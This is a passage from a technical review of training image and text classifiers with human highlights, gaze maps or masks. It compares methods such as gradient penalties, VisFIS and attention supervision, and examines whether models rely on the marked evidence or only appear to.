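In their version of the digits with planted shortcuts, a coloured decoy filled half of each image, on a side chosen at random, and revealed the digit in training but not in the test. The leaf test used laboratory photographs with the background replaced by a uniform colour, so it measured reliance on the background, not accuracy on plants from elsewhere. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three runs, followed by accuracy on the worst group. Each class is one group, except that benign skin lesions are split into those with a coloured patch and those without.

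| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Adversarial search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
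| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

On the digits, combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds worked far better than using either alone. The reason may be that the penalty made the network insensitive to both the decoy and the digit, while interval bounds made it much less sensitive to the decoy than to the digit. With the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was much larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth of the digit's. The result held up when Heo and colleagues varied the settings moderately, but they chose those settings using images where the decoy no longer matched the digit. A project that has masks could create similar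 images by scrambling the masked region.

The results on skin lesions are weaker. Adversarial search scored 4 points higher on the worst group than the gradient penalty, but the standard deviations were 4 and 7 points. Combined training raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 70%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 80% to 70%. The networks still relied on the patch. When the team painted over the patches in benign images, accuracy on those images fell from 99% to 62% for networks trained with adversarial search and from 98% to 82% for those trained with interval bounds, with large variation between runs.

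The contextual decomposition penalty's poor results conflict with those of Rieger and colleagues, who found that it did best on skin lesions. Heo and colleagues point out that their decoys were larger, that they measured accuracy differently, and that they trained small networks from scratch instead of starting from one already trained on photographs. They did not test whether these differences explain the conflict.

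On a small set of photographs from six ImageNet classes, adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered accuracy by 9 points after ordinary training, 6 with the gradient penalty, 4 with adversarial search and 1 with both. On the skin lesion data, training with both methods took seven times as long as ordinary training, while training with the gradient penalty alone took 2.3 times as long.

Later measurements by Ghitu and colleagues also suggest that several of these methods make a network less sensitive to all of its input. They recorded how much the output changed on average when they altered either the irrelevant or the relevant pixels in decoy digits.

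| Training | Irrelevant pixels changed | Relevant pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 497 | 332 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Interval bounds | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Ghitu and colleagues' upper limit on the gradient | 0.9 | 39.4 |

Only the last method left the network much more sensitive to the digit than to the decoy. On leaves, even that method gave almost equal figures, 89 and 98.

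### The four objectives of VisFIS

VisFIS, short for Visual Feature Importance Supervision, combines changed inputs with losses on the explanation. Ying and colleagues designed it for visual question answering after the 2020 finding that random cues worked as well as human ones. It hides an image region by replacing every number in the region's description with −1, and it adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

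- **Sufficiency:** −log(probability of the correct answer), computed from the marked regions alone.
- **Uncertainty:** The Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for all answers and the model's probabilities when it sees only unmarked regions.
- **Invariance:** The sum of the absolute attributions of the unmarked regions, after scaling the whole explanation to a standard length.
- **Alignment:** A term that rewards cosine similarity between the model's attributions and the human importance scores. This similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional.

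The first two terms specify what the model should answer when part of the image is missing, and the other two act on gradients. Ying and colleagues also tried a version of invariance that added unmarked regions to the input and trained the model to give the same answer, but out-of-domain accuracy was slightly lower than with no feedback.

Their main test used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. They grouped the questions by their opening words, which indicate the question type, and split each group 80/20 between the in-domain and out-of-domain sets, choosing at random which set got the larger share. The last column is the rank correlation between the model's explanations and the marks, multiplied by 100.

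| Training | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Agreement with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden, no marks | 71.7 | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| Sufficiency only | 71.9 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty only | 71.3 | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| Invariance only | 71.4 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Alignment only | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 69.7 | 33.3 | – |

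VisFIS scored 7 points higher out of domain than ordinary training and 4.7 points higher than the best method without marks. HINT and self-critical reasoning did not significantly beat that method. With random marks, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training, so its gain depends on which features are marked.

Random marks, however, train the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, so they are not a neutral control. When the team randomised the marks for one objective at a time, random sufficiency marks eliminated the entire gain, while random invariance marks did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.2%. The 4.7 points are therefore a better estimate of what the marks contribute than the 10-point gap between real and random marks.

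The advantage over the best method without marks was smaller on photographs, at 3.1 points on GQA and 1.9 points on questions with human attention maps, the only marks that came directly from people looking at the images. With a larger, pretrained model on CLEVR-XAI, the advantage was 1.1 points.

### Plausible explanations and right answers

The most accurate model in the table agreed with the marks less than the ordinary one did. Across all their models, Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation between agreement and accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). They then sorted 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was, using the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores from ERASER.

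For the most faithful explanations, agreement with people strongly predicted whether the model was correct. The model was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. For unfaithful explanations, agreement barely predicted correctness. This makes sense if the model tends to be right when it uses the relevant objects, because only a faithful explanation shows whether it used them. The relationship also held on the other data sets, though it was weaker on some. This correlation doesn't prove that making faithful explanations agree more with people would make the model's answers more accurate.

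Ying and colleagues also tested three measures of whether a model is right for the right reasons: its accuracy when given only the marked regions, how often its answer stayed the same when unmarked regions were added, and its confidence when given only unmarked regions. VisFIS improved all three. For example, it raised accuracy on the marked regions alone from 49% to 77%, but hiding random regions during training, without using any marks, raised it to 74%.

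If such measures detect good reasoning, they should help predict which models will do well on new data. The team calculated them on in-domain questions and used them to predict the out-of-domain accuracy of models held back for testing. On CLEVR-XAI, in-domain accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-domain accuracy, and adding all three measures gave 0.85. On their own, the measures had correlations of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. The out-of-domain set differed in its mix of question types, so the measures might still be useful for other changes, such as new kinds of image. But a good score on them is not by itself evidence of better generalisation.

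### A separate stage instead of an added loss

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to adding an explanation loss to the label loss. Attributions may misrepresent what a network uses, and the two losses may call for opposite changes to the same weights, so that training stalls or settles on a poor compromise. Their method keeps the losses apart and computes no attributions. It inserts a mapping layer between the layers that extract features from an image and those that classify it, then alternates between two steps:

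1. Update the whole network on the label loss, as in ordinary training.
2. Black out everything outside the highlight and extract features from what is left. Then update only the mapping layer, so that the features it passes on from the full image become more like those of the highlighted part.

Tao and Shokri tested this on small training sets. In one task, the network had to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down. In another, it had to distinguish simple drawings of foxes and cats by head shape. The third used photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

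| Task and number of training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, 50 | 72.6 | 64.9 | 83.9 |
| Foxes and cats, 50 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| Birds, 60 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |

To check, without relying on attributions, what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri cut a vertical slice out of each triangle and had the networks classify which way the resulting pentagon pointed. Networks trained on 50 triangles got 83% right with the two-step method and 71% with labels only. Two networks trained on the same 50 images of foxes and cats gave the same answer 93% of the time with the two-step method, compared with 56% with labels only.

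It is less clear that conflict between the losses was the problem. When Tao and Shokri kept the mapping layer and trained on both losses at once, accuracy on birds fell from 86% to 77%. But on 50 triangles, joint training did about as well as training in two steps.

The savings in annotation also vary. At the study's prices, a label costs 1.2 cents and a highlight 3.6, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. For triangles, training on 50 images with both gave 83.9% accuracy, while spending the same amount on 200 images with labels only gave 82.7%. For foxes and cats, 50 images with both matched 500 with labels only, which cost two and a half times as much.

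Tao and Shokri acknowledge that the method does not stop a network from using a shortcut in addition to the highlighted evidence. When they trained on 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats with a small square in a corner that revealed the answer, accuracy on drawings without squares was 73%, compared with 60% from labels alone. The same method had reached 90% when the training drawings had no squares.

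## How a model can match the highlights without relying on them

Tao and Shokri kept attributions out of training because an attribution can misrepresent what a network uses. A small calculation shows how badly. Suppose a network's output is

tanh(5s)

where s is a shortcut that is always +1 or −1 in the training data. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to +1 and is almost flat at both ends. At s = 1 the output is 0.9999, and its slope is

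5 × (1 − tanh²(5)) ≈ 0.0009

The slope at s = −1 is the same, so a gradient explanation gives the shortcut almost no importance on any training example. Yet the output depends only on s, and it moves from 0.9999 to −0.9999 when s changes from 1 to −1.

Training can even reduce a gradient penalty by making the model rely more on the shortcut. If the output is tanh(s), the squared slope at the training points is 0.18, and flipping s changes the output by 1.5. If the output becomes tanh(5s), the squared slope falls to less than a millionth, but flipping s changes the output by 2. Ross and colleagues' use of log probabilities prevents this only at the last step, where the network turns a score into a probability. The same kind of curve can still occur in an earlier layer.

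### Attention and tagging

Flat gradients at the training points, also the subject of Heo and colleagues' smoothness theorem, are only one way a model can match the highlights without relying on them. A transformer has many layers and heads, so some of its attention can focus on the marked words while information about other words reaches the output through other heads or layers.

This seems to have happened in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, where Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a sentiment classifier on film-review sentences with highlights. They supervised the attention in the top layer, then compared the highlights with attributions from methods they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage probability that a highlighted word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. Attention rollout combines the attention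 weights of all layers, while ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through the whole network.

| Attribution method | No feedback | Top-layer attention supervised | Rollout supervised, close match required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

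Supervising the top layer more than doubled the agreement for top-layer attention but hardly changed it for the other methods, apart from a small rise for ALTI. The classifier still did slightly better on reviews from other sources. On full-length film reviews, for example, its F-score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer training runs turned out badly. The improvement probably didn't come from relying more on the highlighted words, since most of the attributions show no such increase.

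Supervising rollout in the ordinary way changed little. All the methods moved towards the highlights only when Ferreira and colleagues required a close match, as in the last column. The F-score then fell on all four out-of-domain collections, for example from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews. They tested one model on one task and did not alter any words, so their evidence about what the model relies on is the agreement between several estimates.

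*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a similar gap after supervising a single head of BERT. As the penalty grew, a score for overlap with the human marks rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the F-score for the labels stayed about the same. At the paper's chosen setting, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for an ordinary BERT, so the attended words mattered no more to the answer than before. The sufficiency score improved from 0.057 to −0.013, so the attended words alone now supported the answer at least as well as the full text.

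A network with a separate tagging output can more easily match the highlights without relying on them, because the label output can ignore whatever the tagging output uses. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on six data sets and found no correlation between how well a model could tag the highlighted words and how well those words alone supported its label. But they trained the taggers separately from the classifiers, so this shows only that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

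### A direct test with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that researchers have deliberately altered models' explanations with little change in the predictions. To find out whether ordinary training with human highlights can have the same effect, they built a set of images in which they could measure explanations and behaviour separately.

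Each image shows an item of clothing pasted onto a photograph at a random size, angle and position. The classifier has to name the item, which belongs to one of ten classes. The outline of the item serves as an exact mask. Dembinsky and colleagues planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- a background photograph of a particular kind, such as the same type of animal or vehicle
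- a colour tint over the whole image

The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In one test set it matched as often as in training, and in another it was random. Networks trained without feedback served as a check on the design. The stronger the shortcut, the better these networks did on the first test set and the worse they did on the second.

They then added the four VisFIS objectives to the training loss, one at a time. Sufficiency adds training images that show only the item, and uncertainty adds images that hide it, so the paper calls both data augmentation. Invariance and alignment act on the gradients. The table summarises the results for a ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

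| Objective | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Attribution inside the item |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clear gains for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, weaker for tints | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Small, inconsistent gains | Among the largest gains |
| Alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Among the largest gains |

Data augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the objectives that act on gradients. Those objectives improved the explanations most, raising the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 points, even though they did less for accuracy. Results were similar overall for a vision transformer, though it had less room to improve. Using all four objectives together did not give the sum of their benefits, and it often lowered accuracy on images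 where the shortcut still worked.

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks either the item alone or the shortcut alone. Sufficiency most reliably raised accuracy on the item and lowered it on the shortcut, again mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Part of this result is expected, because sufficiency trains on images that look like those of the item alone. Accuracy with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem, but the figures may still be a little too high because the team chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on that same test.

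Blanking out the surroundings removes a square or a background but not a tint on the item itself, which probably explains why tints were harder to correct. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already suggested, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. In their experiments, training with masks improved accuracy on data that differed from the training set, but the improvement did not closely follow how far the attributions moved towards the features experts had marked.

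Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness, because Ying and colleagues had found that an explanation's agreement with people predicts correct answers only when the explanation is faithful. They removed pixels in order of importance and recorded how soon the network changed its answer. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency increased both accuracy and reliance on the item, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods they tried.

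With squares, using all four objectives similarly improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but made the explanations less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the explanation further towards the item than it moved the behaviour. The original explanation was faithful because it pointed to the square, which the network was using. A faithfulness score can therefore fall while a model improves, so it can't replace a direct test of reliance.

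### Human gaze and object masks

Two other studies from 2026 brought models' attention much closer to human gaze or to object outlines, but neither shows whether the models also relied more on the areas their attention maps mark.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs with maps of where people looked, estimated from mouse clicks. Only the attention weights could change, about a third of all the weights. Training minimised

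(change in the final representation)² + divergence between attention rollout and the gaze map

As a control, a second network received the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. The network with the correct maps agreed better with human gaze on all five measures than either the control or the original network. It also attended more to small objects, as people do, while the original network attended slightly more to large ones and the control favored neither. Accuracy was practically unchanged on ordinary, corrupted and unusual photographs.

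The control shows that the content of the gaze maps caused the better match. It doesn't show that the network now relies on the regions people look at, because Knights did not measure how altering those regions changes the network's answers. The first term of the loss makes a change in reliance less likely, since it keeps the final representation close to the original, and the layer that turns this representation into an answer stayed frozen. If the representation were identical for every possible image, the network's reliance on every region would also be unchanged, whatever happened to the attention map. The training objective therefore partly explains why accuracy stayed stable.

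Knights argues that the network did more than copy the maps, because nobody trained it directly to prefer small objects. But the gaze maps reflect that preference, so a network that copied them well would acquire it too. When Knights repeated the procedure with a convolutional network, agreement with gaze fell and accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 68.7%.

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) used object masks to define a penalty for each image, equal to the average Grad-CAM heat outside the mask minus the average inside it. They compared this with training on rougher regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over six networks. Overlap measures how well the trained network's heatmap matches the mask.

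| Images | Overlap, CLIP regions | Overlap, masks | Accuracy, CLIP regions | Accuracy, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2 | 37 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Pets | 4 | 73 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Flowers | 10 | 73 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

Masks produced much better heatmaps than the CLIP regions did, but higher accuracy in only half of the 18 combinations of network and data set. Compared with no feedback, masks raised accuracy in 16 of the 18, by about three points on average. Most of that gain also appeared with the CLIP regions, even though the heatmaps were then almost entirely off the object. Hundal and colleagues ran no control with shuffled masks, so general regularisation could account for much of the gain.

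Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing pixels in the order given by each network's own heatmap. Confidence fell faster in the networks trained with masks, which they take as evidence that attention had more influence on the answer. However, this test removes different pixels from different networks. If two networks relied equally on the object but only one had a heatmap that pointed to it, that network's confidence would fall faster. Removing the same masked object from both would avoid this problem.

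Training on human gaze can affect a model's behaviour as well as its attention maps. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robots to handle objects, using as attention targets the places people looked while operating the robot remotely. It also tested targets that spread attention evenly, concentrated it at the centre of the image, or came from a program that predicts where people look. Real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task. The content of the gaze data evidently mattered, but a higher success rate doesn't show which parts of the image the robot used.

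### Changing the unmarked features

A developer who has trained a model with highlights can test its reliance on unmarked features most directly by changing those features, leaving the marked ones alone and measuring how far the output moves. For a photograph, this could mean placing the same object on backgrounds from other classes. The developer should record the score as well as the answer, since the score can change a lot while the answer stays the same.

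The changes must be large enough. In the tanh example, lowering s from 1 to 0.5 reduces the output only to 0.987, and the shortcut shows up clearly only when s gets close to zero or changes sign. Several unmarked features may also carry the same information. Suppose the output is

tanh(5 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃))

and all three shortcuts equal 1. Flipping any one of them leaves a sum of 1 and an output of 0.9999, so testing them one at a time would find no reliance at all. Flipping all three reverses the output. It is therefore best to change the unmarked features together as well as separately.

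A model that ignores its whole input would also pass, so the developer should change the marked features too and check that the output changes. This check matters because Ghitu and colleagues found that several methods made networks less sensitive to everything.

An altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is a familiar problem with deleting words. Kamp and colleagues got similar results when they masked the words instead, which is mildly reassuring, but a masked sentence is unnatural too. Using parts of other real inputs as replacements is usually safer. The test also depends on the marks, because if an annotator missed some relevant evidence, the output should change when that unmarked evidence does. And if the shortcut is a tint or a writing style, it may be impossible to change it without also changing the marked evidence.

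### Repeating the training with random marks

The next step is to train a second version of the model with random highlights, as a control. The random highlights should be about the same in number, size and shape as the human ones, and the developer should tune both versions equally carefully.

The choice of random marks affects the comparison. People tend to look at the centre of a picture, so a gaze map from another photograph still gives some useful information about where to look. A target that always points to the centre, like the one in *GazeAct*, shows how much of the gain comes from that habit. Random marks can also make a model worse, as they did in VisFIS, so the comparison should include a model trained without marks but with a similar amount of regularisation.

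If a model trained on human marks outperforms one trained on random marks, that shows only that the content of the human marks affected whatever the developer measured. Knights's experiment measured agreement with gaze, which is little evidence of reliance. Accuracy isn't a good measure of reliance either, since fewer than a third of HINT's correct answers on VQA-CP were properly grounded.

### Using an explanation method left out of training

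The last step is to compute explanations with a method that was not used in training. One suitable method for tanh(5s) is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. If the blank value is 0, integrated gradients gives s an importance of 0.9999, while the ordinary gradient gives 0.0009.

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, ran such a comparison on the digits with grey patches. The table shows the percentage of the patch that each method flagged as important and the accuracy on test images with random patches.

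| Explanation method | No feedback | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| *Test accuracy* | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 99.1 |

Training with a penalty on one kind of explanation improved that kind most. After training with the gradient penalty, neither gradient method flagged any of the patch, but LIME still flagged about a third of it. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network still relied on the wrong evidence. LIME's result was probably misleading, because the network's accuracy was 98.8%, the same as that of a network trained on digits without patches. The score rescales every explanation to the same range before counting flagged pixels, so it can count a region whose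 actual effect is tiny.

When a new explanation method disagrees with the one used in training, the developer should therefore go back to changing the features and measuring the output. Agreement is weak evidence if the two methods are closely related. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on gradients improved other gradient-based explanations much more reliably than explanations from LIME or from hiding parts of the image.

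Penalising several kinds of explanation at once helps a little. When Friedrich and colleagues combined all three penalties, the share of the patch that LIME flagged fell to 27.9%. But any explanation method used in the training loss can no longer serve as an independent check.

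## When the feedback improves accuracy

Accuracy is easier to check than reliance because it requires only a test set, not an explanation method, but published results are mixed on whether human marks improve it. In one set of experiments, the same method raised accuracy by more than 15 points on one task and lowered it by about 10 on another. The results are more consistent when grouped by test data, task, quality of the marks and model.

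### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained BERT and ELECTRA, a similar language model, on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. They used the highlights either for joint tagging or to train an extractor that passed only its selected words to a separate classifier. They did the same for natural language inference with 6,318 sentence pairs. The table gives ELECTRA's accuracy for sentiment and F-scores for inference.

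| Test data | Labels only | Tagging | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: film reviews (same source) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sentiment: Yelp | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Sentiment: Amazon | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment: tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference: same source | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference: other kinds of text (MultiNLI) | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

On sentiment analysis, the marks did not improve ELECTRA's accuracy in domain, but they did on most of the other sources. However, extraction did not help on tweets, and tagging did not help BERT on Yelp. On natural language inference, Katakkar and colleagues call the results with and without marks comparable, but this understates the losses for ELECTRA, which dropped about five points on MultiNLI with tagging and nine with extraction.

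The study did not include a control with random highlights or an extractor trained without human marks. A classifier that reads only a short extract might do better on other sites regardless of who chose the words, so some of the 15.7-point gain on Yelp may not depend on what people marked.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar text. They trained a transformer on highlighted sentences from film reviews or highlighted inference pairs, using a loss that compares the model's attributions with the highlights. They tried 18 combinations of attribution method and loss, three of which appear below. The figures are accuracy for sentiment and F-scores for inference, averaged over three runs.

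| Training | Film sentences (same source) | Yelp | Full film reviews | Inference (same source) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, order only | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

None of the 18 combinations was significantly better than training without marks in domain, but many were out of domain. The results depended heavily on the loss. A loss that only requires marked words to outrank unmarked ones was the best of the three losses on MultiNLI but did worse than training without marks on Yelp. On full film reviews, the runs without marks had a standard deviation of almost seven points, so part of the gain there probably comes from avoiding bad runs, as Ferreira and colleagues also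 found.

The gains on inference conflict with the losses that Katakkar and colleagues measured, possibly because the model in Joshi and colleagues' experiments had a lot of room to improve. It started with an F-score of 46 on MultiNLI, far below the 72% accuracy that Stacey and colleagues' BERT reached without marks. The gains on inference also look weaker on a stricter test, which counts an example as correct only if the model is right about the original and every slightly altered copy. With absolute error, this score rose from 74% to 81% for sentiment but stayed between 17% and 18% for inference.

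### Words that mean the same thing in every example

Katakkar and colleagues suggest that marks help with sentiment because they single out a small set of words. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the inference data. If someone marks "amazing" in one review, a model can use that information in almost any other review. In an inference pair, "sleeping" may contribute to a contradiction if the other sentence contains "swims", but to an implication if it contains "napping". A mark on "sleeping" therefore provides little information about the word in general, and marks on 80% of the vocabulary hardly narrow the search for relevant words.

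The success of simple word lists supports this account. Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks on individual film sentences with two published lists of sentiment words, so every listed word counted as marked wherever it occurred. With input × gradient and absolute error, accuracy was 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on full film reviews, about the same as with human marks. The lists did less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling typing errors or names, where only one of the models trained with word lists failed less often than the model without marks.

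The vocabulary figures are weaker evidence than they look. A film review has hundreds of words and only a handful of highlights, whereas an inference pair has about 24 words and annotators mark about six of them. The share of words marked at least once would therefore be higher in the inference data even if words kept their meaning from pair to pair. The account also doesn't explain every gain. Extraction raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Amazon by 11 points, even though only 48% of the words that annotators had marked in film reviews went with the same label there, which is about what chance would give.

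Marks on inference pairs may also lead a model to learn a shortcut, treating shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. When the first sentence implied the second, the marked words in the two sentences had an average overlap of 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. When the sentences contradicted each other, the overlap was 0.09. The gap was smaller for the full sentences, at 0.25 and 0.16, so a model that concentrates on the marked words could learn the shortcut even more readily than it would from the full text.

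Stacey and colleagues did get small gains on inference, using attention supervision and nearly 90 times as many pairs. Nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Missing evidence and extra words

Carton and colleagues examined the quality of the marks. One of their data sets, MultiRC, contains short passages with questions and proposed answers, and the model has to decide whether each answer is right. Annotators marked the two to four sentences needed to decide. A BERT model trained on full passages was 68% accurate when given the full passage and 74% accurate when given only the marked sentences. In one passage, Susan has five friends and calls them all. A model that relied on its own selection of words missed the number and rejected "5" as the number of people she called, but it accepted the answer when given only the human selection.

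In practice, nobody marks the test passages, so the model has to find the evidence itself. To see how accurate it must be, Carton and colleagues randomly removed words from the human marks or added irrelevant ones. The marked words kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of them were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On fact checking and inference, however, the advantage disappeared once about a tenth of the marked words were missing.

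The model answered wrongly in 26% of cases when given only the marked sentences. It answered only 27% of those cases correctly when given the full passage, so the marks turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all cases.

These measurements help to explain why ordinary training on the marks had failed. An extractor and predictor trained together on MultiRC reached 67.0%, compared with 68.1% for BERT without marks. The extractor found only 53% of the marked words, which is less than the 60% or so needed for any benefit. Carton and colleagues then made three changes:

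- Training penalised the extractor more for missing a marked word than for selecting an extra one.
- The extractor selected whole sentences.
- The predictor saw the full text, with labels that told it which words the extractor had selected.

| Task | BERT without marks | Ordinary training on marks | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| Fact checking | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
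| Inference | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, the best version used all three changes, and its extractor found 78% of the marked words. On the other two tasks, the best extractors still missed more than a tenth of the marked words, which is consistent with the smaller gains. The gain on the inference task was not statistically significant. All the gains may be slightly overestimated, because each best version was the best of 36 or 72 settings. The third change also has a drawback, since a predictor that sees the full text can use words outside the selection.

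A fourth idea was to ignore the marks that led BERT to a wrong answer. It made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other tasks, perhaps because it left fewer marks to learn from.

Kamp and colleagues also found that extra words do less damage than missing ones. In a collection of hate speech where several annotators had marked each post, training on every word that anyone had marked mostly worked better than training on only the words that all of them had marked. Both results support generous marking, but Carton and colleagues tested only in domain, as did Kamp and colleagues on hate speech, and there an extra word that happens to be a shortcut does no harm.

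### Different models, different results

In the broadest comparison of tasks and models, Kamp and colleagues applied attention supervision to four small language models on 14 task versions made from six data sets. The table shows how often the average score over three runs improved, and how often the improvement was consistent across resampled runs.

| Model | Improved on average | Improved consistently |
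|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

The average improved in 27 of 56 cases, about what would be expected if the marks had no effect. BERT is the main exception. When it had to recognise sentences that contain an argument, the marks raised its F-score by 14% on topics absent from training but by only 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit on either kind of topic, and ModernBERT improved only on familiar topics, slightly and inconsistently.

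In Carton and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy on the marked text alone gave a rough idea of which tasks would benefit from the feedback. MultiRC showed the clearest potential by this measure and then had the largest gain. Kamp and colleagues tried a similar measure, the sufficiency score. Across tasks, its correlation with BERT's gains had the expected sign but was not significant, and the correlation was weaker still for the other models. The two studies used three and six data sets, too few to settle whether these measures can predict gains, but a small trial run is probably a safer guide than either measure.

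### When an explanation tells the model something new

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) considers the mixed results more generally and distinguishes three roles for explanations. They can be targets that the model learns to produce, inputs that it reads along with the original input, or priors that the developer uses to favour some models over others. Joint tagging uses highlights as targets, while contrast examples and gradient penalties use them as priors.

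The roles that explanations can play in training are partly interchangeable. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher can move the fitted slope to any value either by adding one data point with a suitable label or by changing the prior on the slope. Hase and Bansal chose to study explanations as inputs because earlier work had found that using written explanations as targets did not improve accuracy.

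Researchers invented a counting task in which they could control everything. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The first is an index that stands for four numbers, and the second indicates which pair of them to count. Index 962, for instance, stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second integer is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence has more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s. An explanation lists the index and its four numbers.

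With 500 indexes and ten training sequences for each, a language model trained on labels alone got about 62% of the test sequences right. When it could look up explanations from training sequences with the same index, it got more than 98% right. With ten times as many training sequences but no explanations, it got only 87% right.

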